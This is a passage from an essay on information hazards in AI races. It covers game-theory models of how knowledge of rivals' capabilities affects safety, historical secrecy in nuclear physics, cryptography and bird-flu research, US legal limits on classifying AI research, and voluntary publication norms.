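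Defenders also have new tools. In November 2026, OpenAI and the network company Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source Linux program. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), it uses AI to write small shields that block an attack before a patch is in place, without interrupting service. If these shields work reliably and administrators install them, defenders could regain much of the patching time that automated attacks have taken away, though the shields would not protect employees from a caller who imitates a familiar voice.

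## How knowledge of rivals' progress affects a race

Information about how close a rival is to building a powerful AI can be dangerous even if nobody learns from it how to build one. It includes test scores, release dates, and measurements of how much AI speeds up a lab's own research. A lab that learns a competitor is only a month behind may skip a planned safety test. Such information differs from an idea hazard because the lab that learns it may already know every technique involved.

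Fear of rivals already affects policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Some models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggest that accurate information about rivals makes a race safer, while others suggest that it does not.

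### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, make the best-known case for ignorance. In their model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

- Capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
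- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing.

A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so when μ is large, skill affects the score more than reducing safety does.

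Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the level of safety depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows either team's capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level s is μ/(2e). If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

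If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they are probably behind. The same kind of calculation gives s = c/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower will cut its own safety as far as (1 − e)s, the point at which winning is worth no more to it than the leader's success. To stay ahead, the leader needs

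c(leader) − s ≥ c(follower) − (1 − e)s

which means that s can be at most Δ/e.

Suppose μ = 2, e = 1 and the leader has a capability of 1.5. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the follower's capability. The leader lowers its safety to 0.2 if the follower is at 1.3, which makes the risk 80%, but can choose complete safety if the follower is at 0.5.

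Public knowledge can therefore help or hurt in a particular race. The first row of this table gives the risks from the formulas, averaged over all possible pairs of teams, and the other rows give the risks under different assumptions.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
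| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The second row shows the effect most clearly. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. With μ = 10, there is only a 4% chance that both fall below the level at which they start taking risks. When capabilities are public, the winner is careless whenever the two teams are close in capability, which happens 19% of the time.

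Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing", but they acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and e are low, as in the third row. The fourth row matters more for AI. Enmity (e) measures how bad a team thinks losing would be relative to a disaster, so a team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an e of 0.1, however much it dislikes its rival. At that value, public knowledge is safer unless μ is above about 4. Developers who believe that a failure could kill everyone should have a low e, so the case for ignorance is much weaker for them.

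The column in which nobody knows anything is also of limited use today. Armstrong and colleagues defended that assumption in 2013, arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Labs now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between the last two columns.

### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep capability, safety and enmity, but give the competitor with the higher score only a better chance:

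chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model turns into the earlier one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. In a tied race, giving up 0.04 of safety raises the chance of winning by about 19 percentage points if m is 20, but by only 1 point if m is 1.

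Publishing competitors' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If competitors discover that they are far apart, the follower sees little point in taking risks and the leader has room to take precautions. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The danger from publishing fades quickly as cutting safety does less to help a competitor win a close race. The danger from hidden capabilities fades more slowly, because weak competitors who don't know how far behind they are keep taking risks.

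In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and capability between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, publishing capabilities lowers the risk and leaves everyone better off, unless m is so low that nobody takes risks anyway. A race with an m of 6 is quite decisive, since a competitor that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable and completely careful rival more than 99% of the time. The threshold depends on the chosen values, so it isn't an estimate for AI, but it suggests that the argument for ignorance holds only in a fairly extreme race.

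Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their two effects with Cold War examples. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States was close behind, gave its own programme priority, and launched a satellite four months later. In the same period, Soviet leaders claimed, without proof, to have more long-range missiles than they did. The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

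The second case is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead, so ignorance can't have been the only reason for the build-up. Also, the Soviet Union was bluffing about its capability, and hiding a real one may have different effects.

### When the loser's precautions matter too

So far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality a competitor might cause one with an experiment along the way, even if somebody else finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average:

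overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

If γ is 1, only the winner matters, and if it is 0.5, both competitors matter equally. The risk rises as γ falls, whatever the competitors know about each other.

An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a moral hazard effect, and the published version calls it a public-good effect. Each competitor bears the full setback in the race from its own precautions but controls only part of the overall risk. At maximum enmity, if nobody knows any capability and γ is 0.5, each competitor chooses half as much safety as when γ is 1, unless its safety was already at the maximum. The loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful competitor, so giving its choices more weight lowers the average safety.

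This applies to AI labs that run powerful models internally before release. If a trailing lab could lose control of its model, the leader's careful work would not protect the public from that model. Keeping the leader's progress secret would help only if it made the trailing lab more careful.

### Seeing whether rivals hold back

Both models let each competitor choose its precautions only once. Real labs choose repeatedly and can react to each other, so they can use information in a way these models leave out. A lab may be willing to slow down if it can see that others are doing the same.

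Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, there could be a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

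If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to a safe pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these levels, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the levels are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a firm's internal capability only when the firm deploys a model, after a delay L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can react. With g = 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazard, firms can therefore keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Hiding progress makes restraint harder, the opposite of what one would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' result.

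Transparency has a drawback even here. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop permanently, but each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If they learn slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But when firms learn faster, each also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only moderately, faster monitoring can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, and only even faster monitoring restores it.

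Statements by AI executives fit this kind of model. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements commit them to little, but suggest that both men see a coordination problem as well as a contest.

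Experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but could make them lose their winnings. Seeing the opponent choose the unsafe option nearly doubled a player's odds of choosing it in the next round. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

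These findings are tentative because the researchers looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. Participants also risked only their own winnings, and the researchers didn't compare hidden progress with visible progress. The experiment makes it plausible that learning of a rival's recklessness makes others more reckless, but it can't show whether labs should publish their progress.

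### Sharing ideas and narrowing leads

Sharing techniques changes the gap between competitors as well as what they know about each other. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that publishing algorithms and code would leave competitors closer together in the final stage of an AI race. If everyone had the same methods, only differences in computing power and data would separate developers, and more of them would be near the front.

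Bostrom mainly worries that a leader would lose the option to pause. Suppose a way of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test, and the work can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead must give up either the work or the lead. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

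A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

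Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a rough estimate of the effect. If sharing techniques halves the spread of capabilities, from μ = 2 to μ = 1, while e stays at 1, the risk of disaster with two teams and public capabilities rises from 42% to 67%.

But sharing may also lower enmity. Bostrom points out that developers who expect to share the benefits of AI, even if they lose the race, have less reason to put speed before safety. In the two-team model with public capabilities, the risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to the spread of capabilities (e/μ). If sharing halved both, the risk would stay the same, and if it reduced enmity by more, the race would become safer. The reduction in enmity depends on whether rivals believe the promise to share, and Bostrom notes that the promise isn't credible if the developer can stop sharing at any time.

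Bostrom gives other reasons for openness. Outside researchers could help with safety, perhaps more than with capabilities, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Early openness may also do little harm, since the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage. That argument was easier to rely on in 2017 than it is now. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and goals, and has mixed views on openness about capabilities. His concern about close races applies mainly to openness about scientific ideas and code.

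One reply is that a long lead has its own dangers. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create a general AI and decide its values. Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will gain control of the future. A nine-month lead is reassuring only if the leader would use it to work on safety and could be trusted with the result.

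Others question whether close races are always the dangerous ones. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This supports keeping the leader ahead. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that model in which a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. The follower may then gamble out of desperation because it is so far behind, so narrowing the gap could reduce the risk.

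Differences in computing power also limit how much sharing could narrow a lead. At past growth rates, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lab a lead of about ten months even if its rival uses the same algorithms, which would leave time for Bostrom's six-month pause. If two labs have similar compute, sharing every method could remove nearly the whole lead, so proposals to open all research to rivals are more likely to have this effect when chips are evenly spread.

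### How decisive the present race is

Decisiveness, enmity and the ability to respond to rivals matter most in these models, because changing any of them can reverse the advice about information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that a country may be sure it can win and still gain little by winning. In its model of two states, a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. Near-equality and confidence favour racing.

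Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain competitors are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so the return on extra effort was unpredictable. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and the race had become more decisive. By this measure, the evidence for AI is mixed. Developers are confident enough in larger training runs to spend heavily on them, but estimates of how fast algorithms improve still vary enormously.

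Records of which labs have led over time would be more direct evidence. If a lab that is three months ahead usually still leads a year later, small leads are decisive. Frequent changes at the top would suggest that luck and new ideas matter more than a small lead. The records would have to include internal models, because a lab's best model may be unreleased. Chinese models match American ones within months, which shows that the competitors are close but is not by itself evidence that small leads matter little. A close race is the most dangerous kind if small leads are decisive, and much less worrying if they aren't.

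It would also help to know whether leads grow by themselves. An early advantage could decide who wins if a lab's AI speeds up its research so much that a three-month lead becomes six months and then a year, but probably won't if rivals catch up by copying the lab's work, hiring its staff or finding the same ideas. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside each lab would help answer this, though they are also the kind of progress information that might alarm a rival.

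Finally, labs could measure how much time precautions take. If thorough testing delays a model by two weeks and typical leads last several months, skipping the tests gains very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn against unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress, because a government that wrongly believes the race is decisive may give up safety for an advantage it would not gain.

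## How physics, cryptography and virus research handled dangerous knowledge

Scientists and governments have tried to keep dangerous knowledge secret, most notably in nuclear physics, cryptography and virus research. Nuclear physics is the usual model for special secrecy, but cryptography resembles AI research more closely.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard began to worry about secrecy soon after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money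 from the patent.

The discovery of uranium fission, which Szilard heard about in January 1939, made the question urgent. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may release more neutrons that split others. If each split causes k further splits on average, the number of splits in the nth round is kⁿ, which grows only if k is above 1. Physicists therefore needed to know how many neutrons each split releases and how many of them the surrounding material absorbs. In 1939 Szilard tried and failed to keep the first number secret. In 1940 he helped keep an important finding about absorption out of print.

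Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard but didn't mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

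Szilard's circle cabled a fuller plan on 31 March. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The Columbia group had already put its own papers on hold, two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr accepted it despite his doubts.

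Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing in the profession. The group also feared losing credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. An American press release had wrongly suggested that physicists in Washington had published the French result first. The French overestimated the competition, since only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and this made silence look more futile than it was.

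The Columbia group then published too, so one refusal had defeated a plan that most of the laboratories concerned had accepted. On 22 April the French estimated in *Nature* that each split releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this paper led physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

### The graphite measurement and Flerov's letter

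A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret.

German physicists later measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

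This is the best historical evidence that withholding a single number can matter, but the evidence is limited. At least one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could have spoiled the measurement, and the German army thought sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. Secrecy also kept the result from allies. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them.

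By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and American physicists had become more willing to censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed the others to a limited group, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. The government played no part. karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld* quotes an account of how the *Physical Review* held back its paper on the discovery of plutonium until months after the Nagasaki bomb.

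The committee came too late to stop one paper, a report of the first step towards making plutonium, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. The researchers had not seen the connection with fission, so they had no reason to withhold it. A voluntary system works only if researchers recognise which of their results are dangerous.

The silence also gave the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov a clue to the American work. He had published a discovery about uranium in the *Physical Review* in 1940. The paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog. But when Flerov looked through Western journals for responses in early 1942, he found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build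 one too.

Flerov's inference supports Bostrom's warning that concealing an idea can reveal its value. It is less certain how much his letter mattered, because spies had already told Moscow about British work on a bomb.

### "Born secret" information

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, treated all its information about atomic energy as secret from the moment it was produced. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, officials gave little thought to the principles behind this policy until near the end of the war, when they considered releasing some of the information.

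Congress made the practice permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called *restricted data*, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of material for them. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified without an official having to review it. The rule applies to a private citizen's own ideas as well as to government documents. A second Act in 1954 let industry use some of the information for nuclear power, and officials have since declassified much of it.

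The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge forbade publication, but about six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

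Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have any. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit the spread of these weapons. But the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium also limited it, so we can't tell from the record how much secrecy helped.

### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

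Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removed this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key, which decodes it.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found different practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret until 1997.

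Academics in the United States soon discovered the same things. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. A toy version shows how little there was to hide:

1. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
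2. The recipient publishes 33 and an exponent, 3, and keeps another exponent, 7, secret. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the secret exponent.
3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. The recipient calculates 31⁷, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4.

Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, because the method is secure only if outsiders can't work out the primes from their product. But a mathematician could rediscover the method with pencil and paper.

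GCHQ therefore hid for up to 27 years that it had made the discoveries first, but outside researchers matched Ellis's work after about six years, Cocks's after four and Williamson's after two. GCHQ made little use of its lead, partly because computers were slow. The academic versions later secured online banking and shopping. If nobody outside GCHQ had rediscovered the methods, its secrecy could have delayed those benefits by decades.

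### Voluntary review by the NSA

The open discoveries alarmed the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders on two private inventions, a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and a voice scrambler, but withdrew both after protests. The House Committee on Government Operations later examined such orders, public cryptography and atomic restricted data in a single report.

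The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with academics. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research.

Some cryptographers took part in the arrangement and others ignored it. It depended on goodwill and didn't bind anyone abroad. Even a cooperative employer could not always keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

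The question arose again in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses in existing codes. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

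VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. Unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said that Anthropic paused in October, Google paused in November, and OpenAI also stopped. They said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed claims that it had requested a pause.

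Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Geo News' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American users more exposed.

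Soghoian is probably right that a monopoly on this knowledge won't last, since two labs found weaknesses independently within months. But withholding the methods for a short time could still be worthwhile, because it gives other organisations time to move to the newer "post-quantum" codes, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these codes by the middle of 2027.

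Pausing the research is harder to justify than withholding its results, because a pause may also stop defenders from learning which codes are weak. These secrets also concern what AI has discovered, not how to build AI. Publishing a code's weakness becomes harmless once a new code replaces it, but no similar replacement would make it harmless to publish a better training method.

### The bird flu papers

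In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses.

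In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. This removes the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard, since readers still learn that the virus can spread between mammals.

The board wanted health officials and flu researchers to receive the missing details, but nobody found a practical way to give the details only to them. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

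The board said it changed its mind partly because the revised papers made it clearer that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, and partly because new information suggested that the details would help with surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

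The dispute delayed publication of the details by about six months, with no known effect on misuse. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had read the papers. The dispute had more effect on later research. Flu researchers paused similar experiments for about a year, and the US government began requiring its agencies to check the projects they fund for such risks before anyone writes a paper.

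### Whether American law could classify AI research

The United States has several legal tools for keeping research secret, but none of them gives it general control over AI research.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors can claim compensation for income they lose because of an order, but they can be imprisoned for breaking it. The Act covers private inventions only if someone applies for a patent, so it doesn't apply to a lab that keeps its training method as a trade secret.

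Under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a 1985 policy, the results of *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it rather than invent vaguer restrictions. The policy helps a university group that publishes its AI research. It doesn't cover proprietary research, so a company that stops publishing can no longer use it to argue against control.

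The president can classify information by executive order, but only if the government owns, produces or controls it. That could include work a lab does under a secret government contract, but not research the lab pays for itself. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before sharing certain technology with foreigners, but they generally exempt published research.

AI output about nuclear weapons design may already be secret by law. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act's limits on communicating nuclear data may well apply to AI models. If so, a model that worked out part of a bomb design could produce restricted data without access to classified documents. The Act would still not cover the method used to train the model.

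Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify sensitive AI research. Congress would have to grant it, because courts expect clear legislation for decisions of such economic and political importance. Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a new law and think classification would be sound policy.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would be a second obstacle to such a law. Courts presume that a *prior restraint*, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, that case allows a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article about the hydrogen bomb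 met this test, but there the government could cite actual explosions as evidence of the danger.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The attacks with AI agents in 2026 give the government better evidence of harm, but the attackers used finished models. To suppress a paper on training, the government would have to show that the paper would lead surely and directly to a disaster. Any harm, however, would depend on what people later did with the method.

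The First Amendment also gives more protection to the information that supporters of special secrecy most want to restrict. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export controls on an encryption program, judges considered the code that programmers write and read to be speech. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected, since engineers use them to communicate ideas. Model weights are probably not, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. The government could therefore restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of the insight behind it.

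Even a valid law might be too slow. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review for a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not including the time to write the rule, though Congress can waive many of them.

The government may not need a law if the labs cooperate. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. A lab that agrees to a private request doesn't sue, so no judge decides whether the government could have compelled it. Private requests are faster than legislation, but outsiders can't tell whether officials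 are suppressing a real danger or being overcautious.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The cases differ most in how many people had the knowledge or could soon find it, and in what else someone needed in order to use it.

| Knowledge | Who had it or could soon find it | Physical bottleneck | Who held it | Commercial value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | A few well-equipped laboratories | Uranium, a moderator and huge plants | Universities, then states | A distant hope of nuclear power |
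| Public-key cryptography | Three people at GCHQ, then a few academics | Almost none | A state agency, then universities | Small at first, later enormous |
| Altered bird flu | Two teams and their reviewers | Secure laboratories and skilled staff | Publicly funded institutions | Little |
| General AI insight | Staff at several labs, and capable outsiders | Compute for large models, little for improving existing ones | Mostly private companies | Immediate and very large |

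The nuclear comparison fails mainly because ownership is different in AI. During the war the American government employed most of the relevant physicists, paid for the factories and was the only customer for the bomb. AI researchers work for competing companies, often alongside foreign colleagues, and can change jobs. The physicists also had a common enemy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. Chips are a bottleneck for AI as uranium was for the bomb, but they have many ordinary uses and far more owners.

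Cryptography is closer to AI because its secrets are also general, compact and commercially valuable. But an AI insight may stay secret for longer than Cocks's method did, since testing it can take large experiments that few outsiders can afford. Cryptographers also have a special reason to publish, because they trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Publication therefore makes the codes that survive more secure. Publishing a training method also exposes its flaws, but fixing them may make models more capable without making them safer.

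Virus research offers a precedent for redaction, but a list of mutations is easier to remove from a paper than the central idea of a new AI method. Virologists also depend on public grants, so governments can influence which experiments they do. A company that pays for its own research is harder to influence in this way.

Scientists' desire for credit was a serious obstacle to secrecy in physics. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, and a record of who made each discovery first. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues revive the second idea in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, which recommends private, time-stamped stores of AI findings. The obstacle is smaller now because AI companies already pay researchers well for work they can't publish. But the companies' habitual secrecy may make a dangerous discovery harder to detect, because an outsider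 who notices, like Flerov, that a lab has stopped publishing can't tell whether it is hiding a danger or protecting its profits.

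## Voluntary limits on publishing AI research

American law gives officials little power over AI research that companies fund themselves, so researchers and their employers mostly decide what to publish. Some follow publication norms, which are shared and usually voluntary rules about what to publish, when and to whom. Others have written their own rules or stopped publishing. Both safety concerns and commercial advantage can explain this restraint, and the companies with the most valuable secrets usually have both reasons.

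### From impact statements to non-disclosure

The mildest measure is an *impact statement*, in which authors discuss the harm their work might do but still publish the work in full. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring one in 2020. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and campaign groups, cautioned that researchers seldom have training in assessing risks, and that a published list of possible harms might give ideas to people who want to cause them. One remedy it considered was to show the discussion to reviewers but not publish it.

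Researchers can also delay publication until safeguards are ready, or release weaker versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They can announce a publication date in advance, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing the same work.

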